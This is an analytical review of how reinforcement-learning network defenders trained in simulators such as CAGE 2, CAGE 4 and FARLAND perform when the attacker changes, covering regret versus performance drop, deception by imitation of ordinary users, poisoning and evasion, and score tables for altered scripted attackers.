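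In *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees*, Potteiger, Samaddar and Koutsoukos (2026) gave the CAGE 2 attacker a stealthy exploit that routine monitoring detects 10% of the time, compared with 95% for the ordinary one. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the attacker has just exploited a particular machine, and no alert arrives. Ignoring false alarms, the chance of an intrusion falls to about 5% if the attacker uses the ordinary exploit, but only to 47% if it uses the stealthy one. A defender trained on the ordinary exploit has learned to treat the absence of an alert as a sign that the machine is safe. It receives the same input in both cases, so it can't respond differently until some other evidence appears.

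In the model of Hammar and colleagues, the attacker's strategy is part of the hidden state, so the defender learns which attacker it faces as evidence accumulates. But it cannot recognise an attacker whose strategy it gave zero probability at the start, because Bayes' rule only redistributes probability among the strategies already considered possible. The defender's belief instead settles on whichever known attacker fits the evidence best, even if the fit is poor.

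Le and Stadler approximate the belief by simulating many possible histories and keeping those that reproduce the latest observation. If their simulated attacker could never cause that observation, the procedure as they describe it would run forever.

### A defence the attacker can predict

Hammar and colleagues also prove that at least one optimal defence in their model is deterministic, meaning that it always responds to the same history in the same way. A defender trained against a fixed attacker, or a fixed mixture of attackers, therefore gains nothing in training by being unpredictable.

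Predictability can be disastrous against an opponent who adapts. In rock-paper-scissors, the best reply to someone who always plays rock is to keep playing paper, but an opponent who notices will switch to scissors. Littman's *A Retrospective for "Markov games that people play"* recalls that he developed his approach after realising that a standard learning algorithm would not find a good strategy for the video game "sumo", because a player sometimes has to act at random to fool the opponent. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020) likewise notes that an exact best response in the board game Diplomacy would be deterministic and highly exploitable.

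Finding a defender's weakness is also a learning problem. Le and Stadler observe that once the defender's strategy is fixed, their method could compute the best attack on it. An intruder would need a copy of the defender or many chances to practise against it, and may have neither.

### Performance drop and regret

Two measures describe what happens when the attacker changes from $c$ to $c'$. The performance drop is

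$$\text{Drop}(\pi) = J(\pi, c) - J(\pi, c')$$

and the regret against the new attacker is

$$\text{Regret}(\pi, c') = \max_{\pi'} J(\pi', c') - J(\pi, c')$$

The drop is the difference in one defender's scores against two attackers, while regret is the difference between two defenders' scores against the same attacker. The second defender may specialise in that attacker, but it receives only the observations any defender would receive.

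Suppose a defender can protect only one of two hosts, A and B, and must choose before the attack. An attack on the unprotected host causes a loss of 10, and an attack on the protected one causes no loss. During training, 90% of attacks hit A. The table gives average losses, which are scores with the sign reversed.

| Attacker | Always protect A | Protect A or B, 50/50 | Best possible defence |
|---|---|---|---|
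| Training attacker: A 90%, B 10% | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Always attacks B | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Costs 6 whatever is protected | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Always protecting A is the best policy against the training attacker. If the attacker moves to B, the defender's loss rises from 1 to 10, a performance drop of 9. The regret is 10, because protecting B would have reduced the loss to 0. A third attacker might do its damage before any defender can react. The performance drop is then 5, but the regret is 0 because no other defence would have done better, so retraining would not help.

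Writing $V^*(c)$ for the best score any defender can get against $c$, the two measures fit together as follows:

$$\text{Drop}(\pi) = \big[V^*(c) - V^*(c')\big] + \big[\text{Regret}(\pi, c') - \text{Regret}(\pi, c)\big]$$

The first bracket is how much harder the new attacker is for everyone, and the second is how much worse this defender has become relative to the best. For the attacker that always causes a loss of 6, the brackets are 5 and 0. For the attacker that moves to B, they are −1 and 10. The first is negative because a defender that knows about this attacker can stop it more easily than the original one. The drop alone therefore doesn't show that a defender generalises badly.

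A drop of zero doesn't necessarily mean a defence is good, either. The 50/50 defence loses 5 against the training attacker and 5 against the one that always attacks B, so its drop is zero, but its regret against the second is 5. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which calls the drop the "generalisation gap", makes the same point about a policy that acts at random.

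Regret is harder to measure because nobody knows the best possible score in a realistic simulator. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, estimate it by training a second agent in the same conditions and comparing the two scores. If the second agent falls short of the best possible score, the estimate is too low, so a defender's small measured regret may mean only that the second agent was weak too.

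### One attacker, many attackers or the worst case

If the defender protects A with probability $p$ and the attacker hits A with probability $q$, the expected cost is

$$10\,\big[q(1-p) + (1-q)p\big]$$

With $q = 0.9$ this is $9 - 8p$, so any randomness increases the loss and training pushes $p$ to 1. The resulting defender has the lowest possible loss against the training attacker but no protection if that attacker changes its habits.

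Training on a distribution of attackers minimises the average loss across them. If half the training attackers always hit A and half always hit B, the average loss is 5 whatever $p$ is, so variety alone doesn't lead to the 50/50 defence. Variety is more useful when an episode has many turns, because the defender can watch for signs of which attacker it faces and adapt, though this takes time. *ConventionPlay* (2026), which studies agents that must cooperate with unfamiliar partners, notes that a policy trained on a population may do worse with a particular partner than a specialist would.

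An average can also hide rare failures. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) give the example of a mouse in a maze where the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner. A mouse that has learned to go to the corner scores almost as well as one that has learned to find cheese. They prove that if the cases that distinguish two such goals are rare enough, approximately maximising the average score can produce a policy that pursues the wrong goal. Similarly, if scores range from 0 to 1, an attacker that appears in 1% of training episodes can change the average by at most 0.01, so a defender within 0.01 of the best average could fail against that attacker every time.

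Worst-case training instead chooses the policy whose highest loss against any attacker in a given set is as low as possible. For the attackers that hit A or B, that is the 50/50 defence, whose loss never exceeds 5. Against the training attacker, however, its loss is 5 instead of 1. If the only alternative is an attacker that always hits B, the 50/50 defence has a lower average loss than always protecting A only when the chance of meeting that attacker exceeds 4/9, or about 44%. Always protecting A is therefore better in many situations, provided the attacker does not choose its target after studying the defence.

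The worst case also depends heavily on which attackers are in the set. If one attacker causes a loss of 10 whatever the defender does, and no other attacker can cause more, every policy has the same worst case and the objective can't distinguish a good defence from a bad one. *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (Lanier, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) describes a robot looking for a bowl that an adversary may hide in a locked cabinet. Because failed attempts carry a penalty, training for the worst case makes the robot reluctant to look even when the bowl is within reach. The paper proposes counting only conditions in which some policy can reach a chosen score. Too narrow a range leaves the agent vulnerable to whatever its designers left out, but widening it too far makes the agent too cautious.

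Minimising worst-case regret is another way to deal with attackers nobody can stop, because they produce no regret and so don't affect the choice of policy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy that comes close to minimising worst-case regret also comes close to the best average score on every distribution over the specified set. Their main theorem assumes that the agent can see which environment it is in, but a network defender can't see which attacker it faces. In the two-host example, the lowest achievable worst-case regret is 5, however much the defender trains. The guarantee also doesn't cover an attacker that nobody thought to include in the set.

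### Network defence as a distribution of games

Molina-Markham, Winder and Ridley (2021), in *Network Defense is Not a Game*, argue that researchers have been defining the task too narrowly. A chess program can rely on the rules staying the same, but FARLAND's designers described a spectrum of games whose rules may drift over time. The three researchers therefore define the task as a distribution of network environments. They want defenders tested across that distribution to find where a policy stops working, which a score against a fixed list of attackers cannot show.

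They add that the range of attacker behaviour "should not be arbitrary either", because nobody could then learn or evaluate a policy. The unstoppable attacker in the two-host example shows why. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* similarly concludes that, without some assumption about what training and test environments have in common, it is easy to construct cases where generalisation is impossible. ATT&CK can supply part of that assumption by limiting the attacker to known techniques.

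The paper's title overstates the formal point. The survey shows how to combine a collection of environments into one POMDP by adding to the state a context that is chosen at the start of each episode and stays fixed. A distribution of games is therefore still a game, and a defender trained on it is only as good as the distribution. If the distribution drifts after training, or an attacker changes its methods halfway through an episode, the defender's success in training again guarantees little. The practical advantage is that designers have to state which attackers they have prepared for, and others can check whether the list is reasonable.

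### Why the theory cannot predict the size of the drop

The simulation lemma, a standard result, limits how much a policy's score can differ between two environments with similar dynamics. According to *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022), this limit grows with the square of the effective horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$. Le and Stadler train with a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$, so the effective horizon is 100 turns and its square is 10,000. The lemma therefore allows a large difference in score even when the dynamics differ only slightly.

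*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) derives a version of the lemma that is tight, including its constants, but even a tight bound describes only the worst possible environment. If two attackers never choose the same action in the same state, the dynamics they produce may differ about as much as possible. The lemma is then compatible with anything from no drop in the defender's performance to complete failure.

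In experiments on other games, the effect of meeting an unfamiliar agent has varied widely. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) trained agents in pairs, then matched each with an agent from another pair trained the same way. This reduced reward by 34.2% in one simple game but caused no such problem in two others, presumably because the agents there did not need to coordinate.

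Hammar and colleagues prove that, in their model of CAGE 2, observations alone cannot identify the effects of the defender's actions. Evaluating a defence requires either the full model, including the attacker, or controlled experiments.

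## Training against an attacker that imitates ordinary users

Researchers can't work out from theory how much worse a defender performs when the attacker changes, so they have to measure it. Molina-Markham and colleagues ran an early experiment in 2021 to demonstrate FARLAND. They trained a defender against an attacker built from ATT&CK techniques, then let the attacker mix in activity resembling that of ordinary users. The defender did badly. The claim that small changes in an attacker's behaviour ruin a defender trained on ATT&CK comes from this result, but the experiment measured only how well one algorithm learned while the attacker was deceiving it.

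### The network and the players

The network had 10 nodes, and the attacker's goal was to find a sensitive file and copy it out. A planner chose the attacker's actions. The attacker started with little knowledge of the network, did not know what countermeasures the defender was using, and could not compromise the switches or the software that configured the network.

Each turn, the defender could isolate a host or move it to a honey network, a decoy network that keeps an intruder busy with fake data. The defender lost fewer points for moving a host to an existing honey network than for creating a new one. It earned a larger reward for trapping the attacker than for isolating it, and lost points for isolating or moving a host that was behaving normally.

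The defender mostly observed counts of file copies, web requests, messages, remote logins, failures of these operations, and searches through file contents. It also received counts of quiet and aggressive reconnaissance. Unlike the CAGE 2 defender, FARLAND's defender had to learn for itself which patterns of file copies and logins were suspicious. The file copy count did not distinguish between copies made by employees and copies made by intruders.

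### Results against the known attacker

Molina-Markham and colleagues tried the learning algorithms PPO, APEX-DQN and A3C. APEX-DQN estimates the long-run reward of each action and usually takes the one with the highest estimate. It learns from many copies of the game running in parallel. A3C also runs copies in parallel, but it adjusts the probabilities of actions directly. The researchers ran each algorithm at several learning rates, which set how far each update changes the neural network.

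An episode ended when the attacker stole a real or fake file, or after 100 steps. The longest training runs lasted 5 million steps, or about 120,000 episodes. Episodes therefore averaged about 42 steps, so at least 58% of them must have ended before step 100.

All three algorithms produced defenders that let the attacker take a file, but in the best runs the attacker was inside a honey network and the file was fake. With APEX-DQN at a learning rate of 0.0001, the average reward approached 1. Other settings failed even against this familiar attacker. PPO at a learning rate of 0.01, for example, learned a policy that let the attacker steal the real file most of the time.

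### Results against the imitator

The researchers then repeated the APEX-DQN training with an attacker that also performed "gray-like" actions, their term for the kind of thing a legitimate user does, such as sending a file from one host to another over an encrypted connection. The attacker now stole the real file in most episodes, and the defender "fails to learn a suitable policy".

The evidence for this result is a set of training curves, with no table of final scores, for one small network and one of the three algorithms. The paper does not say how many ordinary-looking actions the attacker added, so readers cannot judge whether the change was small. PPO's failure at a learning rate of 0.01 shows that a poor setting can produce much the same outcome without any deception. APEX-DQN kept its configuration from the first experiment, and a different one might have performed better against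 the imitator.

### Evasion or poisoning

An attacker can mislead a learning defender during training, by interfering so that it learns a bad policy (poisoning), or after training, by behaving in ways that its fixed policy handles badly (evasion). Researchers can tell the two apart only if they control the attacker in training separately from the attacker in testing.

| Attacker during training | Score against the known attacker | Score against the imitator |
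|---|---|---|
| Known attacker | Near 1 in the best runs | No result; this would measure evasion |
| Imitator | No result; this would show whether the damage persists | Poor: the attacker usually steals the file |

The experiment in the 2021 paper compares the top left cell with the bottom right, since the caption of the second figure describes a defender "learning with APEX-DQN" while the attacker deceives it, and the plot is labelled "poisoned". Parts of the paper read as if the researchers had filled the top right cell. They write that they trained a defender on known behaviour and that its performance was "significantly degraded" when they perturbed the attacker. But the paper reports no test of a defender that had already finished training.

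Both the policy and the attacker differ between those two cells, so the difference in their scores is not the performance drop defined in the previous section. The imitator may be harder for any defender, or training may have fallen further short of the best defence against it. The results cannot separate these explanations. A claim about generalisation also needs the first defender's score against the imitator, which the results do not include.

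The result makes it plausible that the imitator would evade a fixed defender, trained only on the ordinary attack, but such a defender might still have stopped many of the imitator's attacks. If training against the imitator had worked, the resulting defender should have done at least as well against it as the fixed one, so its failure would suggest that the fixed one would fail too. But that training failed, and a policy that has learned nothing useful could easily be worse than one that learned to stop the ordinary attack.

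*Network Defense is Not a Game*, by Molina-Markham and colleagues, presents the same two figures under a heading about poisoning. It concludes that defenders trained by reinforcement learning are vulnerable to "simple deception" because they are "playing only one game", in which nobody targets the defender. This explanation does not fit the second figure, where the defender faced the deceptive attacker throughout training and still failed.

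Poisoning also requires the attacker to have some influence over training. In a simulator, the designer controls the simulated attacker, so a real intruder cannot interfere without breaking into the training system. The threat is more direct if the defender keeps learning after deployment, because it then learns partly from what an intruder does on the live network. For a defender that stops learning before deployment, the second figure is better understood as the result of a failed attempt to prepare it for a deceptive opponent.

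### How much imitation could hurt any defender

Imitation reduces the information in the defender's observations, so some of the loss may be unavoidable. Suppose the counts from a compromised host in one turn follow a distribution $P_1$, and those from an ordinary host follow $P_0$. Whatever rule the defender uses to decide from those counts when to act against a host,

$$\text{catch rate} - \text{false-action rate} \le \mathrm{TV}(P_1, P_0)$$

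where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event. It is 1 if the two kinds of host never look alike and 0 if they always do.

If imitation brings the distance down to 0.2, a defender that catches half of the compromised hosts must also act against at least 30% of the ordinary ones, whatever learning algorithm trained it. If one of ten hosts is compromised, the defender isolates or moves an average of at least 2.7 ordinary hosts each turn, and FARLAND's defender loses points for each one.

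The limit is looser over a whole episode because evidence accumulates. The attacker also has to search for the file and copy it, and ordinary users may rarely do both in quick succession. The attacker could space these actions out among harmless ones, but an episode lasts only 100 steps, so a theft that takes 20 leaves at most 80 for imitation. A second defender, trained and tuned against the imitator, would show roughly how much of the loss was avoidable.

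### Tampering with data and acting on the network

Earlier research on attacking reinforcement learning often let the attacker alter the learner's data directly, for instance by adding noise to the images a game-playing agent sees. Molina-Markham and colleagues consider this unrealistic for network defence. The defender's observations come from logs, databases and network traffic, which an organisation can protect with encryption and other standard methods. An intruder who could rewrite them at will would have little need to fool the defender's policy first.

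They are more concerned about indirect manipulation, in which the intruder acts on the network to mislead the defender through accurate records. If a compromised host makes fifty harmless file transfers, the log correctly shows fifty transfers. Encryption doesn't help because nobody has altered the log, and the intruder needs no access beyond what it already has.

The argument is persuasive for data that the attacker does not control, but on a compromised host it is less clear which data that is. Encryption protects a log in transit to the defender, but an intruder with administrator access can change what the host writes to the log. FARLAND's attacker has enough access to replace any program on a host it controls. FARLAND can collect its data from the layer beneath the virtual hosts, out of the attacker's reach, but many organisations rely on monitoring software that runs on the hosts. On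 such a network, an intruder could falsify records from the machines it controls, though it would have more trouble falsifying those from other machines.

### The attacker left for future work

Molina-Markham and colleagues also outline a more capable attacker, which works out what it wants the defender to see. It looks for an observation $\hat{o}$ that will shift the defender's policy in its favour, so that it maximises

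$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi(a \mid \hat{o})}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \hat{r}_t\right]$$

where $\hat{r}_t$ is the attacker's own reward. Since it can't write $\hat{o}$ into the logs, it must then find actions on the network that are likely to produce it. If $x$ is a possible sequence of events, Bayes' rule gives

$$p(x \mid \hat{o}) \propto p(\hat{o} \mid x)\, p(x)$$

and the attacker picks a sequence with a high probability. The generative programs that FARLAND uses to describe its attackers come with tools for approximating this calculation.

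Suppose the attacker wants the defender to isolate a healthy file server, and a burst of failed logins there would make this more likely. The attacker could try wrong passwords from a host it controls, or replace the login program on that host so that a legitimate user's attempts to log in to the server fail.

The experiment seems to have used a much simpler attacker, since the paper describes only added gray-like actions. The paper leaves the full implications of the calculation to future work, along with methods for protecting a defender and assessing how well protected it is. It also doesn't demonstrate an attacker that systematically makes the defender's own actions fail, although it treats this as another realistic threat that FARLAND was designed to model.

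### Experiments with direct tampering

*Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Defence in Software-Defined Networking* (Han, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2018) has been criticised as unrealistic, but it reports detailed results. It trained defenders on an emulated network of 32 nodes, where an attacker spread from three compromised nodes towards a critical server. The defender could isolate and patch a node, reconnect it, or move the server. It received the output of a detection system that caught 90% of compromises. Without tampering, one algorithm saved 21 nodes and the other saved 20.

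In the first experiment, the attacker could reverse the sign of up to 5% of the rewards during training. This delayed learning, sometimes by a lot, but the defenders still found the best actions. False reports about the nodes did far more damage. At each step, the attacker could make one clean node look compromised and one compromised node look clean, choosing whichever pair would most discourage the action the defender then rated best. The average number of nodes saved fell to 3.3 and 4.9. Tampering with only the first three steps of each episode also worked.

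*Adversarial Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability in Autonomous Computer Network Defence* (Han, Hubczenko and colleagues, 2019) used a network of 100 nodes and gave the attacker less information. The attacker could see only 34 or 51 of the nodes and had no access to the defender's policy, so it trained its own defender on the nodes it could see and used that to choose its false reports. In the strongest version of the attack, it compromised the critical server in almost every run. The researchers then had the defender search for changes to its observations that would undo the suspected tampering, which reduced the compromise rate to under 30% on average. This made training much slower, because the defender had to check every node.

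These attacks used carefully chosen errors. Han and colleagues found that random errors in the observations were ineffective. In *Learning automated defense strategies using graph-based cyber attack simulations*, Nyberg (2023) also trained defenders with different volumes of erroneous alerts, and the learned policies still outperformed hand-written rules. Errors that aren't aimed at the defender therefore need not prevent learning, which makes FARLAND's result more surprising.

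The difference may come from what the defenders observed. Han's and Nyberg's defenders received reports from a detection system, whereas FARLAND's received mostly raw counts that the attacker could raise just by being active. If so, better detection software might protect a defender more than a better learning algorithm would. Nobody seems to have tested this by running the same attacker against defenders with each kind of observation.

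### Later research

There appears to be no published replication of the 2021 experiment, and one likely reason is lack of access to a suitable environment. In *Automated Cyber Defence*, Vyas, Hannay and colleagues (2023) list FARLAND as closed-source and report that no open-source environment let its attackers poison or evade a learning defender. They found very few publications on such attacks against deep reinforcement learning and put the problem first in their list of challenges for the field.

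Some later authors have claimed more for FARLAND than its designers did. *Inroads into Autonomous Network Defence using Explained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) credits it with developing agents that can defend real-world networks. FARLAND's designers, Molina-Markham and colleagues, wrote that their examples were meant only to show the danger of ignoring deception, not to demonstrate robust defence.

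Research on poisoning has continued mainly outside network defence, and much of it still assumes that the attacker has direct access to the learner's data. In *SleeperNets* (2024), the attacker alters rewards and observations after each training episode. The agent learns its normal task almost perfectly but also learns a hidden response, or backdoor, that the attacker can trigger later. *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (2024) recommends isolating training systems so that outsiders can hardly reach them. This fits the view that ordinary security can block direct tampering. However, isolation would not protect a defender that learns on a live network, where an intruder can mislead it through behaviour alone.

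*Policy Resilience to Environment Poisoning Attacks on Reinforcement Learning* (2023) is closer to the problem FARLAND addresses, because its attacker changes the environment in which the agent learns. The paper argues that designers cannot anticipate every weakness, so it studies how an agent can recover a good policy after the manipulation. Recovery would also help a network defender, but in FARLAND's experiment it would come too late to save the file.

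In network defence, recent papers deal more with false alarms than with imitation. *Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a check before disruptive actions and proves that, under the expected conditions, this check cannot increase the rate at which the defender disrupts harmless activity. The paper acknowledges that this proof does not cover poisoning or arbitrary manipulation of the data. Limiting false alarms also does not ensure that the defender will catch an intruder who looks harmless. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) reports that its approach is still far from practical use because it is sensitive to false alerts, and warns that automated defenders may give attackers something new to exploit.

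The closest follow-up, from the same group at MITRE and the NSA, is *Training RL Agents for Multi-Objective Network Defense Tasks* (Molina-Markham, Robaina and colleagues, 2025). Its attacker again mixed ordinary-looking actions into a theft of data, but the difficulty increased gradually as the defender improved. During training, the defender performed about as well as one facing only the traditional attack. Gradual training may not fully explain this result, because the network and reward also differed from those in the 2021 study, but a defender can evidently learn despite this kind of deception. The comparison again uses training curves and does not test how a fixed defender performs when it first meets the imitator.

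## Tests against scripted attackers that behave differently

Unlike FARLAND's experiment, later experiments in both CAGE 2 and CAGE 4 tested defenders that had finished training. The simplest way to alter the attacker is to keep its list of actions and rewrite the rule that chooses among them. Some defenders scored better against the altered attacker, while others lost about six times as many points as they had against the original.

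### An attacker that returns to lost machines

Wolk and colleagues ran an early test of this kind in 2022 by altering Meander, the CAGE 2 script that takes over one subnet at a time. Meander keeps a list of the machines it has exploited and does not exploit them again unless its latest attempt failed. This avoids wasting turns on machines it already controls, but it also means Meander never returns to a machine from which the defender has evicted it. The altered script, RandomMeander, drops this restriction and picks its targets at random from all known machines.

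The table gives average scores over 1,000 episodes of 100 turns. None of the learned defenders had trained against RandomMeander.

| Defender | Meander | RandomMeander | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | −972.43 | −794.00 | +178.43 |
| Acts at random | −566.41 | −428.16 | +138.25 |
| Hand-written rule using only *Restore* | −192.62 | −175.22 | +17.40 |
| Multi-Ensemble (five groups of policies that vote) | −19.45 | −26.83 | −7.38 |
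| Ensemble (one group of seven policies) | −19.81 | −26.34 | −6.53 |
| Transfer Learning (one policy, attackers in sequence) | −18.24 | −24.68 | −6.44 |
| Transfer Learning with a learned action embedding | −24.31 | −26.95 | −2.64 |
| Tuned PPO (one policy, attackers mixed equally) | −22.82 | −37.54 | −14.72 |
| HPPO (one policy picks the action, another the target) | −57.89 | −42.08 | +15.81 |

The three untrained defenders make this a strong test because they provide evidence against the obvious explanation for the learned defenders' losses, that RandomMeander is a more dangerous attacker than Meander. RandomMeander did 18% less damage than Meander to a network with no defence, partly because it wasted turns on machines it already held. That comparison alone could understate its danger, since an attacker that is never evicted gains nothing from being able to return. The restore rule is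 a better control because it evicts the attacker constantly. RandomMeander could retake every machine it lost to that rule, and it still did about 9% less damage than Meander.

These controls don't quite prove that the learned defenders were at fault. A good defender evicts the attacker quickly, so Meander soon crosses machines off its list and may run short of targets, but RandomMeander never does. RandomMeander could therefore be easier than Meander for weak defenders and harder for all strong ones. A defender trained against RandomMeander would give an estimate of the others' regret and help to separate the two explanations, but Wolk and colleagues did not report one.

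The absolute losses are small. Multi-Ensemble lost 7.38 points over 100 turns, or 0.07 a turn, which is less than the per-turn penalty for letting the attacker hold one more user machine. Seven extra uses of *Restore* would also account for the loss, and that many are plausible against an attacker that keeps coming back. Even Tuned PPO, which lost the most, finished 138 points ahead of the restore rule.

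Emerson and colleagues found bugs in CAGE 2, so a change of two or three points may not mean anything. In *Interpreting Agent Behaviors in Reinforcement-Learning-Based Cyber-Battle Simulation Platforms*, Claypoole, Cheung and colleagues (2025) reran two of the top competition entries with the official evaluation script and got the same overall pattern as the organisers, but different numbers.

Unlike the other learned defenders, HPPO scored better against RandomMeander than against Meander, by 27%, though it was still the worst of them. Wolk and colleagues suggest that its two-level design made it less finely tuned to each attacker's habits. But HPPO was also by far the weakest of the six against Meander, so it may simply have benefited from RandomMeander's wasted turns, as the untrained defenders did.

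The ranking of the three scripts by damage suggests that predictability matters. An undefended network loses most to BLine (−1134.03), less to Meander and least to RandomMeander. Multi-Ensemble loses least to BLine (−11.50), more to Meander (−19.45) and most to RandomMeander (−26.83). BLine is both the most efficient attacker and the most predictable, and training seems to have removed most of its advantage.

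Wolk and colleagues warn that some untested attacker might do much better than RandomMeander. A better attacker is possible because the official scripts waste many of their actions. Claypoole and colleagues found that about 40% of the attackers' service scans were of machines they had already scanned, and 40–45% of their attempts to gain administrator access were on machines where they already had it. So an attacker could be less predictable than BLine and Meander without being less efficient.

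Changing the network hurt the same defenders far more than changing the attacker did. In one variant, Wolk and colleagues swapped the names and operating systems of two enterprise servers but kept the network's shape the same. Multi-Ensemble's competition total fell from −57.14 to −172.3, while the restore rule and the do-nothing defender stayed within a few percent of their original scores. The learned defenders had memorised facts about particular machines, including which decoys worked on them.

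### Attackers at half speed

In *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, King, Bowman and Huang (2025) made an even simpler change. Their "sleepy" versions of BLine and Meander have a 50% chance of doing nothing each turn, and otherwise make the move the original script would have made. This gives the defender about twice as many turns to respond to each move.

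King and colleagues report that the score of CardiffUni, the CAGE 2 winner, fell by 1,982% in the worst case against these attackers. If that was the 100-turn game against Meander, where CardiffUni normally scores −16.60, the new score would be about −346, well below the restore rule's −193 against Meander at full speed. CardiffUni is one of the hierarchical defenders that pick a specialist for each attacker, and it chose the BLine specialist when it faced the slower Meander.

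Claypoole and colleagues found that CardiffUni's behaviour depends heavily on which attacker it faces. It did nothing on nearly every turn against the script that never attacks, but never chose to do nothing against BLine or Meander. When it was not responding to an intrusion by either script, it usually chose *Remove*, which made up about 56% of its actions. *Remove* works only on a machine where the attacker has ordinary user access, and such uses made up only 0.26% of its actions. CAGE 2 does not penalise such habits, so training did not discourage them.

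King and colleagues ran the same test on their own defender, which receives the network as a graph of machines, files and connections and uses a single policy for both attackers. Its score improved by 50% against the slower BLine and was about the same or slightly better against the slower Meander. The slower attackers are therefore very unlikely to be harder to stop, which makes CardiffUni's sharp drop in score clearer evidence of poor generalisation than the RandomMeander result, where nearly every strong defender scored worse.

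The graph may not deserve the credit King and colleagues give it, because their defender also has no selector that could hand control to the wrong specialist. A single policy without a graph, such as Tuned PPO, might have done just as well, but they compared their defender only with CardiffUni. The version that held up against a slower attacker also reads the machines in a fixed order. When King and colleagues shuffled that order, its competition total fell from −57.30 to −1,950.72, almost as bad as acting at random.

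They also trained graph-based defenders against only BLine or only Meander, then tested them against both. Against the attacker they hadn't trained against, these defenders did about as well as Wolk and colleagues' HPPO, which scores −17.72 against BLine and −57.89 against Meander over 100 turns. For comparison, these are the scores of the graph-based defenders that trained against both attackers.

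| Graph-based defender trained on both attackers | BLine, 100 turns | Meander, 100 turns |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed machine order | −14.09 | −16.94 |
| Any machine order, local view | −15.15 | −17.45 |
| Any machine order, with a summary of the whole network | −14.80 | −16.48 |

If the comparison with HPPO holds for each attacker separately, leaving BLine out of training lowered a defender's score by about 3 points, and leaving Meander out lowered it by about 40. The difference makes sense because BLine rarely takes over other user machines, so a defender trained only on BLine has little practice at protecting them. A score of around −58 is still far better than the restore rule's. The graph-based defenders did noticeably worse against an unfamiliar script, but their scores fell much less than CardiffUni's.

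The defender trained only on Meander also did slightly worse against Meander than the one trained on both scripts. Training on a second attacker may have helped by leading the defender into useful situations that it would otherwise rarely have seen.

### A loss that an untrained defender shares

A defender can also lose points simply because the new attacker does more of the damage that the reward counts. *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping* (Mujtaba, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2026) provides an example, although its subject is how to make a trained defender follow an operator's priorities. The researchers used a 16-host variant of CAGE 2 with three extra servers for logins, data and web pages, which the ordinary reward does not count.

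One of their attackers wanders through the network looking for those three servers. Another wanders in the same way but targets the operational server, which the reward does count. A PPO defender scored −587.69 against the first and −729.19 against the second, which is 24% worse. A defender that only monitors the network did 23% worse against the second, scoring −3,937.68 instead of −3,199.12. This defender has no learned policy that could generalise badly, so the similar percentages suggest that the second attacker causes larger penalties, rather than that the PPO defender failed to generalise. The paper describes the attacker used in training in two different ways, so it is also unclear whether the second attacker was new to the PPO defender.

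The same experiments show that a defender's score can improve while the damage gets worse. Mujtaba and colleagues tested the PPO defender against three BLine-style attackers that it had not encountered in training, each heading straight for some of the extra servers. Its score improved to around −300, but a separate measure of damage to those servers rose from 0.61 to between 0.63 and 0.83. The score improved because the attackers had moved to machines that the defender's reward did not cover.

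### Altered attackers in CAGE 4

In CAGE 4, researchers can create a new attacker by editing the standard script's table of probabilities. *Hierarchical Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Network Defense* (2024) tested trained defenders against four versions: the standard one, one that always uses fast scans, one that always uses slow scans, and one that always stops services instead of sometimes degrading them. Of the defenders tested, H-MARL Expert, which divides its work among several sub-policies, performed best against all four.

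Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026) went much further in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* with an attacker called Wrecker. It has the same actions as the standard attacker but different probabilities in six of the table's eight rows. Rice and colleagues set these probabilities by hand, without searching for weaknesses in any particular defender.

| Attacker's progress on the machine | Standard attacker | Wrecker |
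|---|---|---|
| Knows the address | Search the subnet 0.50, fast scan 0.25, slow scan 0.25 | Search 0.30, fast scan 0.50, slow scan 0.20 |
| Knows the services | Exploit 0.50, search 0.25, check for decoys 0.25 | Exploit 0.80, search 0.10, check for decoys 0.10 |
| Knows the services, subnet already searched | Exploit 0.75, check for decoys 0.25 | Exploit 0.80, check for decoys 0.20 |
| User access | Escalate 0.50, search 0.50 | Escalate 0.90, search 0.10 |
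| Administrator access | Search 0.50, stop a service 0.25, degrade a service 0.25 | Search 0.05, stop a service 0.55, degrade a service 0.40 |
| Administrator access, subnet already searched | Stop a service 0.50, degrade a service 0.50 | Stop a service 0.55, degrade a service 0.45 |

Wrecker also chooses its next machine differently, giving 64% of the weight to machines where it already has administrator access. When it picks one of these, it stops or degrades a service at least 95% of the time. As long as it holds such a machine, roughly 60% of its decisions therefore do direct damage. The standard attacker spends much more of its time exploring.

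Rice and colleagues tested H-MARL Expert and KEEP, the two CAGE 4 defenders whose code and trained policies are public. KEEP is the graph-based defender that King and colleagues entered in the competition, where it came fifth of 14. Each defender played 100 episodes of 500 turns against each attacker, with the same 100 starting networks for each attacker. KEEP's score fell from −187.32 to −1,115.65, and H-MARL Expert's fell from −136.43 to −842.76.

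A set of intermediate attackers shows which changes mattered most to KEEP.

| Attacker | KEEP's score | Extra loss compared with the standard attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | −187.32 | – |
| Wrecker's action probabilities, machine chosen at random | −316.62 | 129.30 |
| The same, with 4% of the weight on machines it already controls | −325.11 | 137.79 |
| 16% | −539.17 | 351.85 |
| 32% | −773.08 | 585.76 |
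| 48% | −928.16 | 740.84 |
| 64% (Wrecker) | −1,115.65 | 928.33 |

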